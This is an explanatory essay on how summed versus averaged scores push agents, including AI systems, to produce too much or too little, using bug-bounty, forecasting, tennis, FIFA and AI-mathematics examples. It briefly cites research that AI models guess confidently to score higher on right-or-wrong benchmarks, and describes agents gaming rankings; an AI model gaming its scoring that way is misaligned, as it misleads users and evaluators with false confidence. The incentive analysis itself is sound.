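# Summed and averaged scores for AI agents, and the incentive to produce too much

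## How scores over many actions are built

Much work comes as a series of separate outputs that someone later judges one by one, such as a security researcher's bug reports, a scientist's papers, a programmer's proposed code changes or a forecaster's predictions. A score over many actions combines those judgments into a single number. Employers, funders and platforms use such numbers to pay or rank people, and AI developers use them to test and train their systems. The simplest ways to build a score are to add up the successes or to average them by dividing that sum by the number of outputs. The choice between the two changes behaviour a good deal, because it strongly affects when someone who can always produce one more output has a reason to stop.

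The incentive to produce too much was a concern before AI, both for universities that reward long publication lists and for companies that pay outsiders to report software flaws. It is more pressing with AI systems, which can write reports, papers and code far faster than people can read them.

### Ten possible bug reports

Suppose an agent, which may be a person or an AI system, has searched a program for security flaws and must choose which of ten possible bug reports to file. Each report it files is an action, meaning one separately scored output. The agent's conviction is the probability it gives to an action proving valid. Its convictions for the ten reports are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05.

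A valid report is worth 1 to the recipient, the company that wrote the program, and an invalid one is worth nothing. The company has to check a report to find out whether it is valid, and each check costs 0.25 (the checking cost). If the agent's probability estimates are accurate, the company gains on average from each report with more than a one-in-four chance of being valid, and five reports meet that condition. Together they yield 3.0 valid reports on average and cost 1.25 to check, for a net value of 1.75. A sixth report would add 0.2 on average but cost 0.25 to check, reducing the net value to 1.70.

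The summed score is the total of the scores for all actions taken, which here are 1 for each valid report and 0 for each invalid one. The averaged score is that total divided by the number of actions. The table shows the expected value of each score as the agent works down its list, starting with the best report.

| Reports filed | Conviction in the last one | Summed score | Averaged score | Recipient's value after checking |
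|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 2.70 | 0.68 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 0.53 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 3.30 | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 3.40 | 0.43 | 1.40 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 3.45 | 0.38 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 3.50 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The summed score rises with every report, so an agent that wants a high sum files all ten, and the recipient keeps 1.00. This is overproduction, because each of the last five reports is worth less to the recipient than its checking cost. The averaged score falls from the second report on, so an agent that wants a high average files only one, and the recipient keeps 0.65. This is underproduction, because the agent withholds four reports that would have been worth more than their checking cost. With these numbers, the recipient does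 worse under the average than under the sum, but if the checking cost were above roughly 0.29 per report, the recipient would prefer one report to ten.

The averaged column also gives the expected valid rate, the share of submitted actions that turn out valid. This rate is 0.60 for the five reports the recipient wants and 0.35 for all ten.

Some platforms keep both a cumulative score and an average. HackerOne runs bug bounties, programmes in which companies pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws. Each researcher has a Reputation, which accumulates over reports, and a Signal, which is the average per report. In HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation*, two invented researchers, Alice and Bob, both have a Reputation of 241, but Alice's Signal is 4.12 and Bob's is 1.35. The company added Signal because Reputation sometimes made it hard to tell good work from a large amount of work. Reputation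 also depends on how each report is judged. According to HackerOne's help page *Reputation*, a valid report earns 7 points, an informative one earns nothing, a "not applicable" one loses 5 and spam loses 10.

A charge is a loss of points or money, either for a wrong submission or for any submission. A recipient can also impose a budget, a fixed limit on how many actions an agent may take in a period. Under portfolio weighting, the agent instead divides a fixed total weight among its actions, and each action counts in proportion to its weight.

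### Selection: the threshold falls to zero

A sum raises volume partly through selection, the choice of which actions to take from a given stock. If an agent earns 1 for a valid report and nothing for an invalid one, its expected score for a report equals its conviction, so any report with a chance of being valid is worth submitting. The action threshold is the lowest conviction at which a scoring rule makes an action worth taking. It is zero for the agent, but the recipient would set it at 0.25. The five reports between those thresholds together give the recipient half a valid report, on average, and require 1.25 of checking.

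Exams that give zero marks for both blank and wrong answers reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper on why AI systems state falsehoods with confidence, applies this point to AI benchmarks that grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that is 5 percent sure of an answer scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining.

Selection also affects how much effort the agent puts into checking whether it is right. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, modelled researchers who divide their time between finding possible flaws and validating them. A researcher who spends time t on finding and v on validating makes D(t) discoveries, of which a fraction Φ are real. With a bounty b for each valid report and time worth W per hour, the researcher's payoff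 is b·Φ·D(t) − W·(t + v). Time spent on validation only lowers this payoff. Weeding out an invalid report saves the company the expense of checking it but earns the researcher nothing, because invalid reports receive no bounty. The researcher therefore does best to set v = 0 and submit every discovery unvalidated. This was a problem well before AI could write the reports. Laszka and colleagues cite HackerOne's figure that programmes marked 54 percent of submissions invalid before the platform began to address the problem in 2015.

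The recipient loses information as well as time. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, point out that authors partly reveal their private sense of a paper's quality by where they choose to send it. Similarly, a company can infer something about a bug report's quality from the agent's decision to file it, as long as the agent holds some reports back. In the example, if the company knows that the agent files only its top five, it can expect any one of them to have a 0.6 chance of being valid. If the agent files everything, the company can't infer anything from the decision to file.

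All of this assumes accurate convictions, but people are often too optimistic. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, cites a survey at a large computer science conference where the median author predicted a 70 percent chance of acceptance and about 25 percent of papers were accepted. An agent that overestimated its chances that much would overproduce even under a rule with the right threshold.

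### Dilution: effort spread thin

The ten reports had fixed chances, but an agent can often improve an item by working on it. A summed score then also raises volume through dilution, because it gives the agent a reason to spread its effort over more items and do each one less well.

An agent has eight hours to divide among items. An item that gets h hours succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8(1 − exp(−h/4)). The chance is 0.1 with no work and rises towards 0.9 with diminishing returns. The first hour on an item adds about 0.18, while the eighth adds only about 0.03. As before, a success is worth 1, and checking an item subtracts 0.25.

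| Items | Hours on each | Chance for each | Expected successes | Recipient's value after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.49 | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.41 | 1.66 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.28 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 3.1 | −0.90 |

A summed score is higher for eight items than for one, and higher still for sixteen. The recipient does best with three, though two is nearly as good. Averaging again errs towards too few items, since a single item has the highest chance of success.

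Dilution is harder to spot than bad selection. Each of the eight one-hour items has a 0.28 chance of success, so each is worth slightly more than it costs to check, and a company that rejected anything below 0.25 would accept all eight. The company loses the better work that the agent could have produced in the same hours. The effect depends on how the chance of success rises with the time spent on an item. If no item had any chance of success before its third hour, an agent with eight hours could not usefully attempt more than two, however it was paid.

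### Paying for what is easy to count

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give a general explanation of why pay that depends on one measure draws effort away from everything else. They studied a worker who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Pay in such a job affects where people direct their attention as well as how hard they work. If volume is easy to measure and quality is not, piece rates may raise volume at the expense of quality. They also give the example of a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, and who stops encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drills whatever the test covers.

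Holmstrom and Milgrom model a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not his courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worthless to the homeowner. How hard the work is for the contractor depends only on the total attention he gives it, and up to some point he is content to work without extra pay. If he is offered a bonus for finishing on time, he puts all his attention into speed, because time spent on detail is just as much work and earns him no bonus. Under a fixed wage, he does not mind how he divides his time and will do as the homeowner asks, so the best contract has no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this even for a contractor who does not mind risk, so risk aversion, the usual explanation for fixed wages, cannot be the reason.

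The result depends on its assumptions, especially that people will do a fair amount of work unpaid and that the unmeasured part is indispensable. Where those hold only partly, the lesson is that rewards for the measurable task should be weaker when the tasks that compete with it are harder to measure. In the bug-report case, the score counts valid finds but not the care the agent takes to sort good reports from bad, or the time the company wastes on the bad ones. The researchers in the bounty model who spend no time on validation are in the same position as the contractor.

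In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to measure quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers traded quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those paid a flat base wage. An earlier version of the study (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2013) described a large rise in output and a sharp fall in quality among those workers, but a small rise in output and no loss of quality among workers already on piece rates. The theory had predicted a weaker effect for piece-rate workers, presumably because they already had a reason to hurry. So a bonus for quantity does not always lower quality, and the size of any drop depends on how much people were already paid for quantity.

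Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, apply the argument to academic journals, where authors split their effort between substance and presentation. In their model, journal review encourages substantive work only if the reward for polish, relative to substance, stays below a limit. That limit falls as polish takes less effort. A review process that did no harm when good prose took weeks can therefore start to do harm even if reviewers behave as they did before.

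### Why cheap output matters

When output was expensive, plain sums did less damage than the ten-report table suggests, because the agent had costs of its own. If writing up a report costs the agent k and a valid report earns it r, the agent files only when its confidence that the report is valid exceeds k/r. With r at 1 and k at 0.25, it files exactly the five reports the company wants, even though it considers only its own payoff. If k falls to 0.07, it files eight, which leaves the company with 1.40. At 0.02, it files all ten. Lawford's model of scientific publishing uses the same rule. An author submits a paper when the return they expect covers the cost of submitting, and when that cost is low enough, the cut-off reaches zero and authors submit every manuscript.

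Companies that receive such work describe a similar change. A convincing vulnerability report used to require someone to understand the code, reproduce the fault, build a working demonstration and explain the impact. Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, notes that anyone can now generate a realistic-looking report with a few tokens. It tightened its rules in March 2026 after its queue of unchecked reports grew by 334 percent in three weeks, almost entirely because of low-quality submissions. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes a similar change in code contributions and mentions that the software project curl ended its bug bounty after a surge of AI-generated reports that each took hours to validate.

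The old barriers to contributing were a crude filter, and GitHub concedes that they kept willing people out of open source. Bounty platforms have begun to restore barriers for researchers through deposits, submission caps and demands for working demonstrations. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models what happens when a company faces this change and leaves its bounty the same. In the model, some expert researchers leave, attackers find more of the serious flaws first, and the company spends less on checking reports. The company benefits overall only if checking was already a heavy enough burden.

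Whether cheap output stays a problem depends on the cost of checking it, which has so far fallen less than the cost of producing it, even when machines do the checking. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written misinformation, cheap models produce a false article for about 0.1 cents, while an AI agent needs over 20 cents to fact-check it, mostly for web searches. Checking costs also multiply with the number of readers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but each person who verifies it has to reconstruct it. If three reviewers had to look at every bug report in the example, at 0.25 each, the company would want only the top two.

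Economists disagree about how lasting the gap is. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect it to widen because computing keeps getting cheaper and human time does not. They also warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, also finds that cheaper production can eventually reduce the amount of verified knowledge, because weak researchers can more easily imitate strong ones, but in his model better verification technology eases the problem. In the example of the ten reports, if checking one cost 0.04 instead of 0.25, even the weakest would be worth checking, and the company would want all ten.

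## The case for adding up every success

At a checking cost of 0.04, an agent scored by the sum files all ten reports and leaves the company with 3.1, while an agent scored by the average still files only its best report and leaves the company with 0.86. Supporters of summed scores have in mind situations like this, where a failure does the recipient little harm and the greater danger is that people attempt too few things.

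A fifth valid bug report lets the company fix a fifth flaw, no matter how many reports the agent has already filed. A summed score gives the agent full credit for that report, while an averaged score gives it a reason to hold the report back, as in the earlier example.

The difference between summing and averaging matters most when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each attempt at a hard problem has a 1 percent chance of success, a researcher who attempts 100 different problems has a 63 percent chance of solving at least one, and 300 attempts raise that to 95 percent. If a solution is worth 500 times the cost of an attempt, each attempt returns five times its cost on average. The researcher's expected average score is 0.01 regardless of the number of attempts, far below that of a colleague who solves only routine exercises.

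### Four thousand problems and 722 manuscripts

OpenAI ran a search of this kind on about 4,000 problems in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 of the problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), and each result took about three hours of computing on average. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases.

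The model made progress on about 9 percent of the problems. Leech and colleagues point out that this is well below the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Judged by its average, the release was worse than the earlier one, even though it contained hundreds of new results. A company that cared about its average would have skipped most of the 4,000 problems.

Failed attempts were cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole search cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with some progress. OpenAI published only the problems with some progress, so outside readers spent no time on the more than 3,600 where the model made none.

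Computers could check part of what OpenAI published. Around 45 percent of the papers came with some code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use the language. The other roughly 400 papers had none. OpenAI warned that some results without a formal version might have problems, and it withdrew three papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues count 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they regard as normal in frontier mathematics.

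A reader of a machine-checked proof still has to confirm that the theorem in the code matches the theorem in the paper. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's count that, for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through the argument. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. Comparing two statements takes far less work than following a long proof, but by mid-November nobody had done so systematically across the release.

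Mathematicians had to read the rest. They began reviewing the papers without access to the model and with summaries of its reasoning for only ten results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI is funding some of the follow-up work through workshops, conferences and special programmes on AI-produced results. In its announcement of the release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company also promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future, which would make the papers easier to read.

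Nobody paid OpenAI by the paper, so the release can't show how an agent responds to a summed score. It does show who bears the burden of high volume. Failed attempts use OpenAI's computing time, readers of machine-checked results have to compare statements, and a mathematician has to work through the proof in each of the roughly 400 other papers.

### Piece rates at a windshield company

In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), the economist Edward Lazear studied a summed score used in ordinary work. Safelite Glass, an American company that replaces car windshields, moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. It guaranteed them a minimum wage close to their old pay, so slow workers did not lose much. It made the change in stages, which let Lazear compare the same worker's output under both systems.

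Under piece rates, output per worker rose by about 44 percent. Roughly half of the rise came from the same people installing more windshields, and much of the rest came from changes in the workforce, since the job became more attractive to fast installers. A given worker's pay rose by about 10 percent, and the company's profits rose too.

An installer could have earned more by rushing, even if the windshields then leaked or broke. Safelite discouraged this by tracing each defect to the person responsible, who had to redo the job on their own time and pay for the replacement glass, so a bad installation lost them money. Installers also couldn't add worthless jobs to their totals, because each windshield was for a customer who needed one.

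Lazear's results therefore support a sum with a penalty for defects, in a trade where customers determine the number of jobs. They are less relevant to bug reports or papers, where the agent decides how many to produce. The Chinese factory workers described earlier did lower-quality work when a bonus for quantity was added to their flat wage, but they did not know that anyone was inspecting it.

### Why Metaculus paid for many forecasts

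Forecasting has no such natural limit. On Metaculus, people give probabilities for future events, and the site combines them into a community forecast. Until late 2023, its main score was a running total called Metaculus points. Its scoring rule was proper, meaning that forecasters get their highest expected score on a question by reporting the probability they believe.

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts, but it doesn't determine whether someone should forecast at all. The bloggers Ross Rheingans-Yoo and Zvi Mowshowitz objected that forecasters gained points on many questions even when they were as wrong as possible. Scott Alexander summarised the complaint in *Mantic Monday*, his column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, by saying that someone who spent one second picking a random number on each of a thousand questions would outscore someone who spent an hour researching one.

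Metaculus's founder, Anthony Aguirre, responded in February 2021 in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule*. In Alexander's account, Aguirre argued that the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions, so it makes sense for the average forecast to earn a little. Accurate forecasts still earned far more than inaccurate ones, which gave people a reason to try. Those who only wanted points would do best to copy the community forecast. Copying doesn't change that forecast, but it can make it look more certain than it is, a problem Metaculus was working on. Alexander was partly reassured, but still found it discouraging that careful guesses would earn fewer points than mechanical copying.

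In a post on forecasting tournaments, Nuño Sempere and a co-author thought that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median without thinking about the questions. They considered this less harmful than some other bad incentives, because few people would enjoy copying for long, and newcomers who start from the median and adjust it slightly may improve it while getting a lot of practice.

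In the comments on the post, a developer of the software behind another forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, supported Aguirre's priorities, saying that getting people to forecast at all had been a much bigger problem there than which questions they chose. That site scored forecasters relative to the crowd, so copying the crowd's forecast scored the same as not forecasting. Another commenter replied that a copy has some value because it makes it harder for later bad forecasts to move the community forecast. But copies can also make it harder for good forecasts to move it. Metaculus uses a time-weighted median, and a large number of copies at 35.8 percent can hold it there when better-informed people arrive with a different number.

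### A summed board and an averaged board

In 2023 Metaculus replaced its points with two rankings. Baseline Accuracy ranks forecasters by the sum of their Baseline scores, and Peer Accuracy ranks them by the average of their Peer scores.

The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p). A forecast of 50 percent scores 0 either way, while one of 80 percent scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between the natural logarithm of the forecaster's p and those of the others, so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero. Metaculus averages both scores over the time a question is open, and counts the period before someone's first forecast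 as zero.

Metaculus said in its announcement that it uses the summed board to recognise people who forecast on many questions, and the averaged board to recognise those who research relatively few in depth. In a longer note on its decisions, Metaculus said it wanted a score that suited newcomers and that people could reliably raise with time, effort and skill. The Peer score adjusts for how hard a question is, so it compares busy people who answer different questions more fairly. Metaculus averages these scores after adding zeros for anyone with fewer than 40 questions. It concedes in the note that an average may discourage strategic users from joining some questions, which is the main complaint about averages among supporters of sums.

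Metaculus has combined features of both boards in its prize tournaments since March 2024. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that a forecaster's rank depends on the sum of their Peer scores, with zero for any skipped question. Their share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of that sum, which encourages people to forecast early and on every question. This still rewards volume, but only forecasts that beat other people's add to the total.

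Metaculus chose to score comments with an h-index. A score of 10 requires at least ten comments with at least ten upvotes each. Total upvotes would have encouraged people to write many weak comments, and average upvotes would have discouraged them from commenting.

### When a sum does not reward noise

An agent that maximizes its expected total score takes every action with an expected score above zero. It has no reason to overproduce as long as every action that is worth less to the recipient than the effort of checking it has an expected score of zero or less. Forecasting scores can meet this condition because a poor forecast can lose points, but upvote totals may not, because a dull comment that gets two upvotes still adds to the total.

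A proper scoring rule measured against a baseline can meet this condition for forecasts. Suppose that an event's true chance is q, a forecaster reports r and the baseline forecast is b. Using the same scale as the Baseline score, the expected score is

100 × [q log₂(r/b) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − r)/(1 − b))].

The expected score is highest when r equals q, so it rewards honest forecasts. It is zero when r simply repeats the baseline, b, and negative when r is a worse guide to the event than b. The table shows the expected scores for an event with a true chance of 80 percent when the community forecast is 70 percent.

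| Forecast | What the forecaster did | Expected score against chance (50%) | Expected score against the community (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Guessed badly | −49 | −73 |
| 50% | Had no idea | 0 | −24 |
| 70% | Copied the community | +24 | 0 |
| 80% | Worked out the true chance | +28 | +4 |
| 90% | Was overconfident | +21 | −3 |

Random guessing does badly against either baseline. A person who picked numbers uniformly at random between 0.1 and 99.9 percent, the limits Metaculus allows, would lose about 43 points per question on the Baseline score. Someone who made the thousand one-second guesses that critics worried about in 2021 would now lose about 43,000 points.

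Copying the community forecast still raises a forecaster's score on the Baseline board, because that forecast usually beats chance. A forecaster who copies an accurate 80 percent forecast on each of three questions earns 83 points on average, while one who researches a single question until they can justify 95 percent averages only 71. Metaculus recognises the problem and hides the community forecast at the start of many tournament questions.

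A sum rewards copies unless its baseline is what the recipient already knows. If the baseline is the community forecast, a copy earns nothing and the better forecast in the example earns about 4 points. That is a small reward for working out the true chance, and some people may not bother. Aguirre's rule gave points for copies to encourage participation. This made sense if the points brought in people who went on to improve the forecast, and scoring the copies took little work because a computer scores every forecast once the outcome is known.

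The bug-report score in the earlier example doesn't meet the condition, because even the weakest reports have a positive expected score. Subtracting 0.25 from the score for every report, to account for the work of checking it, would fix this.

The condition also assumes that people care about their expected total. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that most real forecasting contests give prizes only to those at the top of the ranking. A forecaster far behind may gain from a wild forecast that lowers their expected score, because only an unlikely win would earn them a prize. Metaculus's tournaments spread the money more widely but pay nothing to anyone with a negative total, so someone well below zero has little to lose from another bad forecast. Metaculus considers the rule essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions.

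Independence also matters for the value of the forecasts. If ten questions in a tournament all depend on the same election, a forecaster who reads that election correctly gets credit ten times for one insight. Metaculus typically changes the weights of questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament.

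## The case for averaging over actions

A company that receives a bug report from a stranger would like to know how often that person has been right before. A running total of points is a poor guide because it rises with activity as well as accuracy. Lewis (2023), in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, imagines a newcomer to Metaculus who is more accurate than every existing user. Under the site's old points system, the newcomer would have needed a long time to reach the top of the ranking.

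An average measures accuracy regardless of volume. Someone with 18 valid reports out of 20 has the same average as someone with 90 out of 100. Lewis thinks a diligent regular usually does more for a forecasting site than a brilliant visitor who soon leaves, but that people who want the best forecast should sometimes prefer the visitor's judgment.

An average also penalizes the agent for weak actions without anyone having to set the size of the penalty. Subtracting 0.25 for every report works only if the company knows that checking a report takes effort worth 0.25, and the true figure may vary a lot from one report to the next. To calculate an average, the company only has to count reports and successes.

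### When another action raises an average

Suppose an agent has taken n actions with a total score of S, so its average is S/n. It is considering one more action, which has conviction p and scores 1 if valid. The expected change in its average is

(S + p)/(n + 1) − S/n = (p − S/n)/(n + 1).

This is positive only if p is greater than S/n. The action threshold of an averaged score is therefore the agent's current average.

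This is why the agent with ten possible bug reports files only the best one, which leaves the company with 0.65 instead of 1.75. The company wanted every report with a conviction above 0.25, but after the first report the agent would file only those above 0.9.

The threshold also differs between agents. An agent that averages 0.8 withholds a report it is 50 percent sure of, while one that averages 0.3 files the same report. The company therefore loses the most from its best researchers. An agent that averages 0.1 gains by filing a report with a 0.15 chance of being valid, even though such a report is worth less than it costs to check. So averaging doesn't prevent overproduction by agents with very poor records.

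Luck can also change the threshold if the agent learns each result before deciding whether to file another report. If its first report is valid, its average is 1 and no further report can raise it. If the first report is invalid, its average is 0 and any further report is worth filing.

### Luck and easy questions

Short records are unreliable. Suppose one researcher is right 60 percent of the time and files two reports, while another is right 90 percent of the time and files twenty. The weaker researcher has a 36 percent chance of a perfect record and the stronger one only 12 percent. The weaker researcher has the higher average about 32 percent of the time.

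Lewis's rank on Good Judgment Open ranged from the top 0.1 percent to well below average, depending on the set of questions. In his best set, which had a dozen questions, he often gave an event about a 20 percent chance when the crowd gave it 40 percent, and none of those events happened. In his worst set, a single question accounted for most of his poor score. He warns that judging forecasters by their best finishes would reward overconfidence, because bold forecasts score very well when they happen to be right.

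An average also depends on how hard the questions were. Good Judgment Open's main measure is an average Brier score. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Lewis points out that forecasters can get as close to zero as they like by waiting until the day before a question closes and putting 100 percent on the obvious answer.

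Comparing forecasters with others who answered the same questions removes some of this advantage, but they can still gain by choosing where to compete. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 2 percent chance when the true chance is 8 percent. A forecaster who says 8 percent beats the crowd by an average of 0.0036 on the Brier score. If the crowd says 40 percent and the true chance is 20 percent, a forecaster who says 20 percent gains an average of 0.04, about eleven times as much. A forecaster whose average lead over the crowd is 0.02 would therefore lower that average by answering the first question, even with the correct probability.

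Lewis adds that political questions on the site tend to attract weaker forecasters than technical questions do, which makes the crowd easier to beat. He sees some benefit in this, because it draws good forecasters to questions where the crowd is doing badly. He worries more that people near the bottom might stop forecasting if their standing depended on accuracy, although their forecasts still contain useful information. Others might learn more slowly because they feared damaging their rank.

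### Tennis players who rose without playing

The men's tennis ranking used an average for its first 17 years. The Association of Tennis Professionals (ATP), then a players' union, published the first ranking in August 1973 to determine who could enter tournaments. According to *The Rankings That Changed Tennis* (Buddell, 2023), the ranking divided a player's points from the past 52 weeks by the number of tournaments he had played. The divisor was at least 12, the number of tournaments that the players' leaders thought made someone a full-time professional.

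A player could rise in this ranking by not playing while his bad results from the previous year expired. A top player could also win a small tournament and fall, if the points for winning were below his average. Buddell, writing for the ATP, says the organisation recognised both as flaws.

*Looking back at 50 years of rankings* (Petkovski, 2023) describes how Yannick Noah missed Wimbledon through injury in 1986. The ATP divided his points by 16 instead of 17, and he rose to third, the highest ranking of his career. He overtook Boris Becker, who had just won Wimbledon for the second year running and stayed fourth. In 1977 Guillermo Vilas won 16 titles, still a single-season record, but finished the year ranked second to Jimmy Connors, who won eight.

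Noah was injured and Vilas kept playing, so neither case shows a player avoiding matches to protect his average. But Petkovski reports that leading players had little reason to add tour events to a short, successful schedule, and that many took well-paid exhibition matches instead. The money would have been attractive under any ranking, so it's hard to tell how much the average contributed.

In 1990 the ATP began counting only a player's best 14 results from the past 52 weeks. An extra tournament could no longer lower his total, which brought back the main weakness of a sum. If the company in the bug-report example counted only an agent's best five reports, the agent would file all ten, because the failures would not count. Players complained about the new ranking too. In 1992 Ivan Lendl objected that someone could have 15 lousy results and lose nothing, as long as he had 14 better ones.

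The ATP changed the ranking again in 2000. For most players, it counted all their results at the four major tournaments and the nine next most important ones, plus their five best results at smaller events. Players had less freedom to choose which results counted, but a bad week at a small event still did them little harm.

### Football teams that avoided friendlies

National football teams avoided matches more deliberately. From 2006 to 2018, football's governing body, FIFA, ranked men's teams by their average points per match. Abernethy (2018), in *Dynamic Network 3*, gives the formula for the points from one match:

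P = M × I × C × T.

M is 3 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. I is the importance of the match, which is 1 for a friendly (a match outside any competition), 2.5 for a World Cup qualifier and 4 for a match at the World Cup. C is a factor between 0.85 and 1 for the strength of the two teams' continents. T is 200 minus the opponent's rank, with a minimum of 50. FIFA averaged the points within each of the past four years and added the four averages, giving older years less weight.

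Under this formula, a team could earn at most about 600 points from a friendly. A European team that beat the 50th-ranked team, also European, in a qualifier earned 3 × 2.5 × 0.99 × 150, or about 1,114 points. If it won six such matches in a year and then beat the world's second-ranked team in a friendly, it would earn 588 points for the friendly, and its average would fall from 1,114 to 1,039. Any team averaging over 600 for the year would lower its average by playing a friendly, even if it won.

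FIFA used the ranking to seed the World Cup draw, so a higher place could mean easier opponents. Romania's response is the best documented. Its federation took advice from a consultant on how the ranking worked, according to The Day's *Romania, Wales set to be surprise World Cup top seeds*. Romania then played only one friendly in the year before the July 2015 qualifying draw, and Wales played none. Romania ranked eighth in the world and Wales tenth, and both became top seeds, ahead of Italy and France.

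England, by contrast, played five friendlies in the year before the draw for the 2014 World Cup and missed a top seeding that it would have won by cancelling one of them, according to The Set Pieces' *Beating the system*. IBTimes UK reported that Poland later went almost a year without a friendly and entered the top group of seeds for the 2018 World Cup, while Spain and England were in the second.

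These teams also had to win their competitive matches. Romania was unbeaten in its European Championship qualifiers at the time, and Poland won eight of its ten World Cup qualifiers. By avoiding friendlies, they kept lower-scoring matches from reducing their averages. FIFA listed this way of influencing the ranking among the problems that its replacement formula would reduce or remove.

The new formula, introduced in 2018, adds points to a team's existing total or subtracts them after each match:

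new total = old total + I × (W − E).

W is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. E is the result predicted by the two teams' ratings, 1/(1 + 10^(−d/600)), where d is the team's rating minus its opponent's. I is again the importance of the match, now ranging from 5 for some friendlies to 60 for the last rounds of the World Cup. In FIFA's example, a team with 1,300 points beats one with 1,500 in a qualifier worth 25. Its expected result was 0.32, so it gains 17 points and its opponent loses 17.

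This is a sum measured against a baseline, like the forecasting scores that compare people with the crowd. If the ratings are accurate, a team's expected gain from an ordinary extra match is zero. FIFA's *France on top as new Ranking formula introduced* (2018) explains that teams now keep their points when they don't play. A team that suspects its rating is too high can still protect it by not playing, but it can never lose more than 10 points in a friendly.

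### Dividing by a minimum count

A recipient can keep the average and still encourage agents to do more by setting a minimum divisor, m. The score is then the total S divided by the number of actions n or by m, whichever is larger. The table applies several minimums to the ten reports.

| Reports filed | Plain average | Minimum of 3 | Minimum of 5 | Minimum of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
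| 2 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With a minimum divisor of five, the agent files exactly five reports and the company gets the full 1.75. The divisor stays at five for the first five reports, so any report with a chance of being valid raises the score. A sixth report would raise the divisor to six and lower the score, because its conviction of 0.2 is well below the 0.6 average of the first five.

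The agent files exactly the minimum in the other columns too, and would do so with almost any list of reports, so the minimum is in effect a quota. Five is the right quota here because exactly five reports are worth checking. If the program had few flaws, and the agent's best convictions were 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02, the agent would still file five reports. These would cost 1.25 to check and contain about half a valid report on average. To choose a good minimum, the company has to know the checking cost and have some idea of how many reports will be worth checking, so it loses the advantage of not needing an estimate.

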